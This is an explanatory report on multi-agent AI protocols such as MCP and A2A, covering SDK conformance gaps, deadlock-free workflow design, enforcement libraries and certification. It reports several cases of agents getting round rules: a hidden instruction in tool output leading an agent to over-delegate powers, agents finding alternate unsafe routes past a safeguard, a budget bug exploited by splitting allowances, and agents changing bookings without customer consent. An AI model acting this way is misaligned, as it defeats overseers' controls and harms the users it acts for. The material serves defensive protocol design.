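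After that last step, only 5 of the 39 suspected behavioural gaps remained, compared with 27 of the 44 structural ones. In one rejected case, the function did not check that the connection had been set up, but another layer of the SDK had already refused the message. A developer who asks a language model whether code follows a specification should therefore check the answer before relying on it.

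The method can also miss gaps. It skipped 136 of the 485 behavioural rules for the Python SDK and 146 for the TypeScript SDK because it found no relevant code. Many of these rules probably apply to applications rather than SDKs. But if an SDK ignores a rule completely, there may be no relevant code to find, so the method could skip that rule too.

### What the study found

Sun, Liu and colleagues confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven rules were unenforced in both, so the 32 findings concern 25 different rules.

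| What the SDK failed to enforce | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| A required field | 1 | 2 |
| A numeric range | 3 | 0 |
| The format of a web address or other identifier | 3 | 12 |
| The format of a template for such identifiers | 2 | 2 |
| The encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| A check required before an action | 1 | 1 |
| A limit on what the other side supports | 1 | 1 |
| An authorization rule | 0 | 1 |
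| Total | 13 | 19 |

Most of the findings are about formats, and some of these are open to dispute. By default, the JSON Schema standard doesn't require software to enforce a stated format, so a library that doesn't check web addresses may not be breaking a rule. However, the SDK developers reproduced and confirmed the findings.

The gaps in required fields are fewer but more relevant to handoffs. In one type, the SDK fills in a default value when a required field is missing, so the application can't tell whether the sender supplied the value. If the Lyon schema required an approval field and a library filled in "not needed" whenever it was absent, the executor would see "not needed" even though the sender had never entered it. An investigator who looked only at the executor's context window would probably blame the sender for a false entry.

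### Why the official suite found nothing

The official MCP suite ran 30 scenarios on each SDK, and both passed all 42 applicable checks. A second suite, from the company Yaw Labs, scored them 96 and 94 points and found no failures in required checks. Neither suite revealed any of the 32 gaps.

Both suites test a running server from outside and mostly send it valid messages, so they were unlikely to find a missing limit. Even a suite that tries to send a forbidden message may be unable to, because its client may be built on an SDK that blocks the message. Sun, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of running programs by using a simple client without an SDK.

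The perfect score shows that the SDKs can connect, handle ordinary requests and return correctly formed responses, but not which invalid messages they would accept.

The new policy on traceability files might not fix this problem, because it covers sentences with MUST or SHOULD, and a limit such as 0 to 1 may appear only in the schema. Maintainers could generate tests for those limits automatically, much as MCPGuard does.

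### Thirty-two public servers

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested whether the gaps affect real applications by sending malformed but harmless values to public MCP servers written in TypeScript, including some from Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Two of the values were the web addresses that a client gives for its website and icon when it connects. All 32 servers that completed the connection accepted both.

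Accepting a malformed website address for the client is harmless if the server never uses the address. Servers were less likely to accept a malformed value when they had to act on it. Of the 21 servers that let the client request a resource by its identifier, 15 rejected a malformed identifier, 5 looked for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and 1 accepted the request. The other 11 servers did not offer this function.

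Application developers can fill a gap that an SDK leaves, and many do so where it matters to them. A known gap in an SDK is therefore only a possible cause of a failure. An investigator still has to find evidence in the log that a message the specification forbids passed through the gap and changed what an agent did.

### Changes since the tests

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against MCP revision 2025-11-25. They finished by 10 July 2026, and revision 2026-07-28 has since replaced the one they used. They are withholding details of the gaps until the developers fix them, so outsiders can't yet tell how many remain.

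The new revision changes features involved in some of these findings. Model Context Protocol lists the proposal to deprecate sampling, the feature that contains `costPriority`, as final. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that at least 12 months must pass between deprecation and removal. The revision has already removed the opening handshake, in which the servers accepted the malformed addresses, and clients now send their details with each request. Servers could still accept malformed addresses in those requests, because moving a field doesn't add a check to it.

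### Broken rules and missing rules

A program can behave badly without breaking any rule in its specification. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a study of five agent protocols, distinguishes such behavior from breaches of the specification. Zheng and Zhang wrote 11 security principles of their own and classified each violation of them by what the protocol's specification required.

| Class | Who requires the property | Example |
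|---|---|---|
| Mandated | The specification, with MUST | MCP servers must sanitize the output of tools |
| Recommended | The specification, with SHOULD | MCP servers should make credentials expire |
| Hardening | Only Zheng and Zhang's principles | A2A sets no limit on the powers an agent can pass on |
| Completeness | Only their model of a complete protocol | A protocol at the white-paper stage barely defines its message format |

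Strictly, software fails conformance only when it lacks a property that the specification requires. Zheng and Zhang suggest reporting such a failure as a compliance problem, and a hardening gap as a feature request or a contribution to the specification. Their analysis found 33 violations among 55 combinations of protocol and principle, but because conformance failures and hardening gaps differ so much, this count does not mean that 33 rules were broken.

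It can be hard to judge whether software meets even a mandatory requirement. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference SDK did nothing to sanitize tool output, and they count this as a breach of the specification. But the specification places this requirement on servers, and an SDK developer could reasonably leave sanitizing to whoever writes the server. A tester would also struggle to define a passing result, because tool output is often ordinary text, and an instruction hidden in it can look like any other sentence.

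Zheng and Zhang also sort findings by where the fault lies. The specification may allow the bad behaviour (an inadequate specification), or it may forbid the behaviour while the software permits it (a conformance gap). Sometimes both are at fault, and sometimes the documents don't determine what should happen (an underspecified rule). They include a further category for mistakes in their own formal model, a useful precaution because people can make errors when they turn informal text into exact rules.

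A hardening gap doesn't by itself prove that a protocol is inadequate, because the protocol may not have been meant to cover the missing property. There is a strong case that A2A should cover limits on delegated powers, since delegation is what the protocol is for. The case is weaker for requiring an audit record of every operation, which a company could reasonably handle in its own systems.

### Perfect conformance to an inadequate protocol

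Even if the Lyon system received a perfect score in tests that included forbidden messages, the library would still accept a record without an approval status, because the schema makes that field optional. A stricter library that rejected such a record would violate the specification and score lower.

The agent that sent the message "block" and the release agent that received it and shipped the software anyway could also have passed every test in the TCK, because A2A has no rule about vetoes.

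Better tests of the same type can't find rules that are missing from the specification. The formula for a conformance gap starts with the specification's rules, so it can't count a rule that nobody wrote. By this formula, a protocol without any rules would have no gaps. MCP's traceability files have the same limit because they start with the MUST and SHOULD sentences in a proposal.

A test of whether a protocol is adequate has to begin with the receiver's decision. The tester picks two situations that call for different actions, such as approval granted and approval missing, and lists the truthful messages that the rules allow a sender to send in each. If the same message is possible in both, and the receiver has no other source of information and no safe alternative, the protocol is inadequate. The original Lyon schema fails this test because a record without the approval field is valid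 in both situations. If the field is required, a truthful sender has to write "granted" in one and "pending" in the other. The tester can check this from the schema alone, before anyone has written an SDK.

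## Proving properties of a protocol's design

The fault in the Lyon booking schema is visible in a single message, because the approval field is optional. Other design faults lie in the order of messages. Two agents may each wait for the other, or one may act before it receives a message that should have stopped it. Such a fault may appear only after an unusual combination of choices, so tests of running software can miss it. But a small protocol has few enough possible runs that a program can check them all before anyone builds an agent, and some kinds of protocol have been proved never to get stuck.

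### A protocol for three roles

Suppose a planner, a worker and a reviewer prepare the contract for the room. A developer gives them these instructions:

| Role | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Planner | Send the task to the worker. If the contract needs review, wait for the reviewer's verdict. Otherwise wait for the worker's draft. |
| Worker | Wait for the task and write the draft. If the contract needs review, send the draft to the reviewer. Otherwise send it to the planner. |
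| Reviewer | Wait for a draft, then send the planner a verdict. |

Each set of instructions looks reasonable, but the planner and the worker decide separately whether the contract needs review. The planner may go by the price and the worker by the cancellation terms. That gives four cases:

| Planner decides | Worker decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Review | All three finish |
| Review | No review | The planner waits for a verdict and the reviewer for a draft, while the draft lies unread in the planner's queue |
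| No review | Review | The planner waits for a draft that went to the reviewer |
| No review | No review | The planner gets the draft, but the reviewer waits forever |

The last three cases are all deadlocks by the definition in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026). A state is deadlocked if no participant can take another step and at least one still has something to do. A protocol is deadlock-free if no run can reach such a state. In the last case, the deadlock doesn't harm the booking. A developer who tested only with cheap, flexible contracts and expensive, strict ones would see the planner get its result every time.

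To repair the protocol, the developer can let the planner alone decide and make it tell the others. The whole protocol then looks like this:

```
planner -> worker: task
choice by planner:
    review:
        worker -> reviewer: draft
        reviewer -> planner: verdict
    no review:
        worker -> planner: draft
```

A mechanical rule called projection derives each role's part from this text. Each role keeps only the lines that mention it, as a "send" or a "receive". At the choice, the planner sends its decision to every other role that appears in either branch.

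| Step | Planner | Worker | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | send task | receive task | |
| Choice | send decision to both | receive decision | receive decision |
| Review: draft | | send draft to reviewer | receive draft |
| Review: verdict | receive verdict | | send verdict |
| No review: draft | receive draft | send draft to planner | |

All three now follow the same branch, so nobody waits for a message that no one will send.

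### Charts, types and model checkers

A message sequence chart draws one run of a protocol, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. This is the run with a review, leaving out the planner's decision messages:

```
planner            worker            reviewer
   |----- task ------>|                  |
   |                  |----- draft ----->|
   |<------------- verdict --------------|
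```

A session type describes one role's part in a notation that a compiler can check. With `?` for receiving and `!` for sending, the worker's type is:

```
planner?task . planner?{ review:    reviewer!draft . end,
                         no_review: planner!draft . end }
```

The compiler can reject a worker program that sends two drafts or sends a number where the draft belongs. It can also reject the protocol itself. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) requires any role that isn't involved in the message announcing a choice to have a part that fits every branch. If the planner announced its choice only to the worker, the reviewer's part would be "receive a draft" in one branch and "finish" in the other. These can't be merged, so the reviewer has no type and the design fails the check.

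A model checker is a program that explores every state a protocol can reach and tests a property in each. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. For the developer's original instructions, it would report a deadlock and show the two conflicting decisions behind it. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the system, so people usually check small versions. Zheng and Zhang limited their models of agent protocols to two or three agents and two capabilities. A failure in a small model is a real failure of the design as modelled, but a pass doesn't guarantee that a larger system is safe.

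*Kiko* (2026) uses a protocol language called BSPL, which specifies what a sender must or must not know before it can send each message. BSPL doesn't specify an order of messages, but an order can follow from these requirements. For example, a booking protocol could require the executor to know an approval number before it sends a booking. BSPL also rules out conflicting values within one run, such as two different prices for the same booking.

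Language models can deadlock. *DPBench* (2026) tests them on the dining philosophers puzzle, in which each diner needs two forks and shares each fork with a neighbour. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. Five agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model and the worst performer tested, deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs. One round of messages made no clear difference, but three rounds reduced deadlocks to about zero, as did instructions to take the forks in a fixed order. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the protocol. However, after three rounds of messages the agents did what they had announced only 76.2% of the time, so exchanging messages does not guarantee that they will avoid deadlock.

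### Workflows that cannot deadlock

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a working tool that implements projection. The developer writes the whole workflow as one text, in which every choice and loop has a named owner. ZipperGen then derives a program for each agent and adds the messages that announce the owner's decisions.

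Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs produce exactly the completed runs that the text allows, apart from the added announcements. They also prove that any partial run can be completed, which is their definition of deadlock-freedom. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs.

The announcements are necessary even when no agent seems to need them. In one example, a planner sends a plan first to a human reviewer and then to an executor, and both report to an orchestrator. If the orchestrator handles whatever arrives first, it may take the executor's result before the reviewer's critique, and then the run can't finish as specified. An announcement that a review is under way makes the orchestrator wait for the critique.

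ZipperGen treats each model call as a step with typed inputs and outputs. Ordinary code does the sending and waiting, so the model has no control over who receives a message. The model may write a bad draft, but it can't skip the reviewer unless the workflow lets it make that choice. The only assumption the proof needs about the model is therefore that its output has the right type.

The proof assumes that each sender's messages arrive in the order they were sent. It also covers only runs that end, which requires every loop to stop and every model, tool and person to answer. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return to future work. Even in a deadlock-free workflow, a planner would wait indefinitely for a reviewer that never replies, so the proof doesn't help a lead agent tell a slow agent from a stuck one.

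A deadlock-free workflow can also have its steps in a dangerous order. In the example with the orchestrator, the executor may carry out the plan while the reviewer is still reading it. Bollig and colleagues intended this, because the critique should affect only the final summary. But if the plan were to sign for Salle Bellecour, the executor could sign before the reviewer objected. If someone notices that the order matters, a developer can put the approval before the signature in the text, and projection will then preserve that order in every run.

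In a small experiment, models wrote workflows while the system was running. Each workflow had to split an arithmetic problem among three calculators and return 0 as the whole answer if any division was by zero. Six models had ten runs each, with up to eight attempts per run. Three models never produced a workflow that passed ZipperGen's checks. GPT-4.1 passed on the first attempt every time, but only 6 of its 10 workflows gave the right answer. The other four applied the rule to the division alone and returned −10. The models are old, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the four wrong answers show that a model can misread the task and still write a workflow that passes the checks.

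### Keeping a model to the protocol

In ZipperGen, code determines what happens next, whereas in many agents the model picks a tool at each step. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that makes such an agent follow a protocol by changing which tools the agent can use.

A protocol in Concordat is a tuple P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ). S is a set of states, A a set of actions, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The rule δ gives the possible next states for each state and permitted action. For an agent that handles refunds, δ might be:

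| State | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify identity | verified or denied |
| verified | propose refund | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | a person decides | refunded or denied |

When a developer defines the agent, the Concordat library checks that every state is reachable and has a path to a final state. It also rejects a modified version of the agent that adds a shortcut, such as an instant refund without approval. While the agent runs, the library offers the model only the tools that the current state permits. If the model calls any other tool, the library rejects the call before it has any effect. The model can request a decision from a person but can't make that decision itself.

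Sikaroudi can therefore guarantee that no tool runs outside its permitted state and that a legal way to finish always exists, but not that the model will take it. These guarantees hold only if the agent has no other access to the tools and the library has no bugs. Version 0.0.3 had a bug that accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its own allowance by splitting it with another agent. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

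Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. When first asked to confirm, the customers pushed back with remarks like "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
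| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zero violation counts with the library were guaranteed, because the library and the scoring used the same test for consent. The test looked for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the customer's last message, so "yes, but not that one" would have counted. The standard agent's violations are more informative, as is the finding that neither difference in tasks passed was statistically significant. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. The benchmark's own score also missed most violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because the database ended up as expected.

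Enforcement can reduce task success much more than this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews another τ-bench study, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Concordat's airline protocol covered every tool that could change the database, which probably explains part of the difference.

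### Why a proof can't cover truth

A checker can prove that the planner receives a verdict, that the verdict comes after the draft, and that it is either "approved" or "rejected". A reviewer that approves every draft without reading it satisfies all three properties. Because the proof works by showing that the run can continue after either verdict, it is valid for any model but can't determine which verdict the draft deserves.

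Digital signatures don't solve the problem either. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. A signature proves who sent the request, but the sender may be lying about what happened. PCM, short for proof-carrying messages, therefore routes an agent's tool calls through a separate signing service that the agent can't control. The receiver can then check a claim about a tool call against a record that the sender didn't write. In the Lyon example, the receiver could use such a record to confirm that the finance system had returned "approved", but not that the venue was a good choice.

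The meaning of a requirement is also hard to check, because someone has to translate it into formal terms first. If the translation is wrong, a proof based on it can be valid but about the wrong requirement. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They give most of the main findings in their review the lowest certainty rating, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

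### Beliefs or public commitments

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when FIPA defined its messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine if an agent conformed to such a language. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restates the argument:

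1. The definition of a message is a constraint on its sender. For example, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it.
2. To verify conformance, one must prove that the sender's program satisfies this constraint.
3. Nobody knows how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program.
4. So nobody can verify that a program conforms.

Checking only the form of the messages is trivial by comparison. According to *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, Singh made the same objection in 1998. It still applies to language models, because an observer can ask a model what it believes, but the answer is another message that may be false.

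Wooldridge replaced belief with a definition of knowledge based on the states of programs. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the system that the agent can't distinguish from the current one. This is close to the idea behind the aliasing theorem. The executor knows that finance has approved only if finance has approved in every situation that would give the executor the same context. Verifying an agent by this definition requires an exact model of its program. Wooldridge gives one for a simple example system, but nobody has a comparable model of how a large language model behaves. The definition is more useful for judging a protocol, because a designer can work out what a receiver would know if everyone followed the rules.

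Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, defines messages by public commitments rather than beliefs, because outsiders can't determine beliefs uniformly when developers build their agents differently. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates this with a football match, where the referee calling a foul makes it a foul, but a player or fan saying the same word has no effect. Under such rules, "approved" would permit a booking only if it came from finance. If the venue promised to hold the room until Friday and then sold it on Thursday, an observer with a record of the promise and the sale could establish the breach without knowing what the venue's agent had believed.

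*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent's deployment makes impossible to keep. For example, an agent might promise to report back when finance replies, even though nothing will restart it after it sends that message. The broken promise would show up in the log, but only after someone had relied on it. A developer can prevent some of these cases by letting an agent promise a follow-up only if it has a tool that schedules one.

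### Sound protocols in combination

A proof usually covers one protocol, but agents often take part in several. Suppose that in one protocol the planner sends the worker a budget, and in another the worker sends the planner a draft. Each protocol consists of a single message and can't deadlock by itself. But if the planner waits for the draft before sending the budget, and the worker waits for the budget before sending the draft, neither will ever send anything.

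*Speak Now* (2026) describes how to prevent such deadlocks by programming agents to react to messages as they arrive instead of stopping to wait for a particular one. If every protocol is deadlock-free and every reaction finishes, any exchange still in progress can eventually continue. Whether deadlock-free protocols remain deadlock-free when combined therefore depends on how the agents are programmed.

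Safety rules can also fail when protocols are combined. Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations of agent protocols, most of them joined by a bridge, a program that passes content from one protocol to the other. Of the 21 security properties they checked, 20 failed. In one kind of failure, an operation that needs consent under one protocol is also available through another that has no consent step. In Lyon, the booking system's MCP server might require confirmation before signing, while an agent for the same system accepted bookings without it. An executor that used the agent would break neither protocol's rules, but nobody would have confirmed the contract. The fault would be the lack of a rule requiring the same consent on both routes.

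In Zheng and Zhang's main example, a hidden instruction in a tool's output crosses the bridge and causes an A2A agent to pass on more powers than it should. This relies on two gaps they had already counted in the individual protocols, MCP's unsanitised tool output and A2A's unlimited delegation. The figure of 20 out of 21 therefore doesn't measure how often sound protocols fail together. Zheng and Zhang have not yet published the full failure traces or confirmed the failures in running software.

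### Why pairwise checks miss loops

Agreements between pairs of agents can be impossible to satisfy all at once, even without an attacker. Suppose one agent arranges transport, another the venue and a third the catering for a one-day meeting on either 11 or 12 March. Transport and the venue need the same day, and so do the venue and catering. But transport and catering share a van, so they need different days. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. Heng gives an abstract version of this example.

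Without the shared van, the requirements would form a chain from transport to the venue to catering. Transport could pick either day, the venue could match it, and catering could match the venue. Choosing in order like this works for any network without loops (a tree), as long as every option one agent allows has a match among its neighbour's options, because each agent has only one neighbour that has already chosen. In a loop, the last agent to choose has two such neighbours, and they may require different things of it.

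Heng takes the general result from database theory. Requirements that agree pairwise can always be met together if the overlaps between agents form a tree, but if the overlaps contain a loop, some sets of requirements agree pairwise and can't all be met together. Checking larger groups doesn't solve this in general, because for any group size there is a set of requirements that passes every check of that size but is impossible to meet as a whole.

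A team can avoid the problem by having one orchestrator hold all the shared fields and every other agent check only with it, since this arrangement is a tree. It also helps to compare actual decisions instead of possible ones, because once transport, the venue and catering have each fixed a day, at least one pair will detect the conflict.

Loops of translations between formats have a simpler check. If every translation is reversible, the network is consistent exactly when going around any loop returns the original value. The number of comparisons needed is:

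|E| − |V| + c

Here |E| is the number of translation links, |V| is the number of agents and c is the number of separate networks. For the three agents that convert the length of a beam, the formula gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so one comparison is enough to reveal the wrong conversion factor.

Heng looked for such inconsistencies in the published results of programs that match terms between seven vocabularies about academic conferences. Each program produces a network of "same as" links covering every pair of vocabularies. In 23 of 45 networks from 2018 to 2024, a chain of links made two different terms in one vocabulary equivalent, although no pair of vocabularies showed a conflict on its own. In the 2025 results, for example, five programs merged "author" with "author of paper". Such a chain suggests that a link may be wrong but doesn't prove it. In 2025, 41.7% of the links on these chains were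 missing from the expert reference, compared with 27.0% of other links, but the reference is incomplete.

Language-model agents made the same kind of mistake. Heng built 40 tasks from candidate links that contained a hidden conflict. When one agent saw all the candidates, it resolved every conflict. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies and software merged the results, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 tasks. A check of the whole network found all nine, but a pairwise check found none. The agents could not notice these conflicts because each saw only one pair, so the fault lay in the procedure, which merged their work without checking the whole network.

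Repairing the nine conflicts was harder than finding them. The software reported each faulty chain to every agent with a link in it, and each agent deleted its part of the chain. The agents removed 47 links in total, although one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough, and average accuracy (F1) fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Heng proves that finding the smallest repair can be computationally hard even when the conflict is easy to detect, and recommends checking for conflicts before the team commits to a result.

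## Whether a protocol can be certified

If a venue's sales agent came with a certificate, the company that wants a room in Lyon could connect its executor to the agent without first testing every message. How much testing the company could skip depends on what the certificate covers, and there are at least five possibilities.

| What someone certifies | What a buyer would learn | Closest existing scheme |
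|---|---|---|
| A specification's design | For example, no run can deadlock | None, only published proofs |
| An SDK | The library follows the specification | MCP's SDK tiers |
| A deployed endpoint | This client or server works as its owner runs it | Hosted conformance tests, interoperability events |
| A handoff schema used with named models | These models pass on approvals and respect them | None |
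| A person's knowledge | The holder understands the protocol | The MCPA exam |

Only a certificate for the handoff schema would directly address the unwanted booking. A proof about the design could also rule out the booking, but only if the designer had thought to prove that approval comes before signing.

### MCP's SDK tiers

Developers choosing an MCP library used to have no standard way to find out which features it supported. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed sorting the libraries into three tiers by measurable criteria. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System* sets these requirements, among others:

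| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new revision comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

A score of 100% excludes pending and skipped tests, tests of experimental features, and any test under dispute. Excluding disputed tests is fair to developers, but those tests are probably the most likely to involve rules that can be read in two ways.

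The SDK Working Group, part of the Model Context Protocol project, assigns the tiers. It must record its reasons and can demote a library whose tests fail for four weeks in a row. In August 2026, the project's *SDKs* listed five of the ten official libraries in Tier 1, and the project has since announced that the Ruby library has joined them. The five include the Python and TypeScript libraries, in which MCPGuard had found 32 unenforced rules that summer.

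A single label can also hide which parts of a library work. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an August audit, the PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Authorization accounted for 38 of the 40 failures. The library had also never had a stable release, so it stayed in Tier 3. It might still suit a developer who needs only a server and doesn't mind a version below 1.0.

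### Tests of running endpoints

A company that builds on a Tier 1 library can still run a faulty server, for instance if it has not upgraded or if a gateway in front of the server changes the messages. The hosted tests that Carleton introduced in September are for deployed clients and servers.

A hosted test checks a product only against the test program. At an event organised by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, companies test their products against each other. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* sets out the rules. The tests cover authorization. They check whether a client can identify itself, get an access token from an authorization server, and use the token to reach an MCP server. One test needs three products because one company's login provider has to confirm the user's identity to another company's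 authorization server.

After each session, the participants report which features worked in their partners' products, and the organisers accept only reports that don't contradict each other. In the published results, a feature gets a tick if it worked with at least one partner. A product needs only one tick in the summary table to count as successful.

In an imaginary example from the rules, a client called SuperIDE and an authorization server called MegaIDP can't complete one type of login together. Other clients can complete it with MegaIDP, so MegaIDP's published table has a tick for that login. A SuperIDE customer who relied on the table would expect the login to work. The OpenID Foundation will also publish the individual reports, where the customer could find the failure.

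The Foundation plans to present the results between 7 and 9 December 2026. They should help a company control which clients can reach its servers, but an executor with a valid token could still book a room before finance approves it.

### An exam for people

The first official certification for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for people. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Introducing the MCPA* describes the Model Context Protocol Associate exam as a beginner-level, 120-minute multiple-choice test that is "coming soon". The exam covers the protocol's purpose, components, interactions, security and uses.

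The certificate is valid for two years. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced in November that it would release a new revision every six months, so a holder's knowledge could be about four revisions old when the certificate expires. A certified developer could still make the approval field optional, because MCP leaves that choice to whoever writes the schema.

### Standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The announcement includes no certification scheme. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on identity,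 authentication and authorization.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are working on similar questions with groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Their goals in MCP's November roadmap are for agents to reach servers under their own identity or one that a user has delegated to them, and for an agent's sub-agents to have less authority than the agent itself.

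All this work concerns who is allowed to act. None of these schemes certifies adequacy, meaning that a receiver that gets correct messages has what it needs to act correctly, and no other public scheme seems to do so yet.

### Four assumptions behind a certificate

Anyone who wants to certify a protocol as a whole has to assume that:

1. The protocol is a stable object, so a result from this year will still apply next year.
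2. People can state the properties it must have.
3. Tests of those properties predict what happens in use.
4. The result still holds when someone combines the protocol with other parts.

If all four are true, a buyer can rely on the certificate without repeating the tests. There is a serious objection to each, and the best reply is always to narrow what the certificate covers.

### Protocols keep changing

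Anthropic counts the current revision of MCP as the fifth. That revision removed sessions and changed small details, such as the error code for a missing resource. A client that checks for the old code would no longer recognise the error. A buyer would therefore have learned little from a June certificate about a server that its owner upgraded in August. A2A has the same problem, as Ghumare notes that version 1.0 broke every parser written for version 0.3.

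A certificate could cover a single dated revision of a protocol. Every MCP request includes its revision, so both sides can tell whether a certificate applies. The new release schedule also gives testers time to prepare, because the maintainers will stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release and will accept only critical fixes in the last month. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027.

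When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate, it expected that developers who adopt the current revision won't have to rewrite their transport code for later ones. This now looks optimistic, because in the November roadmap the maintainers want local servers to use the same HTTP transport as remote ones, and they want to redesign the format of tool results. Certificates might therefore need renewal twice a year. Since SDKs adopt new revisions on their own schedules, as Model Context Protocol points out, buyers would also have to compare certificates for different revisions.

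### Properties that are hard to state or observe

An MCP server can return ordinary content and structured data in the same result. The maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that this has confused developers and led to inconsistent implementations. For example, the booking server might return the text "Room reserved" together with a record whose status is "held". If one client shows its model only the text and another shows only the record, the first model will probably treat the booking as final, while the second may treat it as only a hold. Until the maintainers settle how the two forms relate, a tester can't say which client is right.

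Other rules are clear enough, but compliance with them isn't visible in the messages. *Conformance Coverage*, panyam's record of what the official suite tests, lists five requirements from one proposal about registering clients. The suite tests one and excludes four. One excluded rule requires clients to be prepared for a failed registration, but no rule defines what a prepared client would send.

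A defender of certification can reply that trying to write a test is a good way to discover such problems, and that a certificate can list the rules it leaves out. MCP's maintainers plan something similar on a larger scale by generating an SDK from the specification, checking it with the conformance suite, and treating unclear passages that cause mistakes as documentation bugs.

The most important properties of a handoff are easy to state. For example, an executor must not book while approval is pending, and it must be able to book once approval arrives. But it is hard to think of every such condition beforehand.

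### Models that read one message differently

The conformance suites for MCP and A2A test software without a language model, so they can't show how a model will interpret a message. Interpretations can differ widely between models, as they did in Sun and colleagues' experiments on weakened approvals.

A certificate can account for differences between models by naming the models it covers. A well-designed message can also make the choice of model matter less, as explicit confidentiality limits did in experiments by Wang, Goyal and colleagues. Testing a schema with several models can therefore measure how much it depends on the model that receives the message.

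The certificate would still expire when a provider updates one of the models. For a hosted model, the buyer may not know when that happens.

### Certified parts in combination

Protocols that work well separately can fail together, and so can features of a single protocol. MCP has three ways to deal with a server that hasn't finished: tasks, subscriptions and progress notifications. In their roadmap, the maintainers warn that these could end up with different rules for cancelling work and reporting errors, and they plan to review how the features fit together. Certifying each feature separately would not reveal such a conflict.

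Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten clients and ten servers make 100 pairs, and adding ten authorization servers makes 1,000 groups of three. The best approach is to test the combinations people plan to use and name them in the certificate.

US health care shows what can happen when a certificate covers only single products. Under rules that took effect in 2014, certified record systems had to produce patient summaries in a common format, so that one clinic could hand a patient over to another. In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) collected 91 sample documents from 21 health software products, including certified record systems, and recorded 615 errors and differences in how the products expressed data. Some of these broke the rules of the format, but the format permitted others, so two systems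 could follow the standard and still have trouble interpreting each other's data.

The same programme asked clinics and hospitals to complete at least one exchange with another vendor's system or a government test system. In 2020 the government added a requirement that developers test their certified software in real settings and publish the results.

A conformance test can show which product broke a rule, but not that two permitted choices are incompatible. An interoperability test can reveal that incompatibility, though a failure doesn't show which side is at fault. Neither test shows whether a doctor will act correctly on the summary, and similarly, a certificate for agents doesn't show whether the model will act correctly on the message it reads.

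### A proposed acceptance test for a handoff schema

The test proposed here would fill that gap. It is based on the experiments on handoffs and is not an existing scheme. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

1. The testers write 40 booking cases in 20 pairs. The two cases in a pair are identical except that finance has approved one booking and not the other. An executor that refuses everything therefore fails half the cases.
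2. Two sender models read each case and fill in the schema. The testers compare the 80 records with the facts.
3. Three receiver models get every record, for 240 runs. The testers note whether each receiver books the room, asks a question or declines.
4. The receivers also get 20 records that contradict themselves, for example with the status "granted" and a note that finance has not replied. The right response is to ask.
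5. As a control, the receivers get perfect records that the testers wrote themselves.

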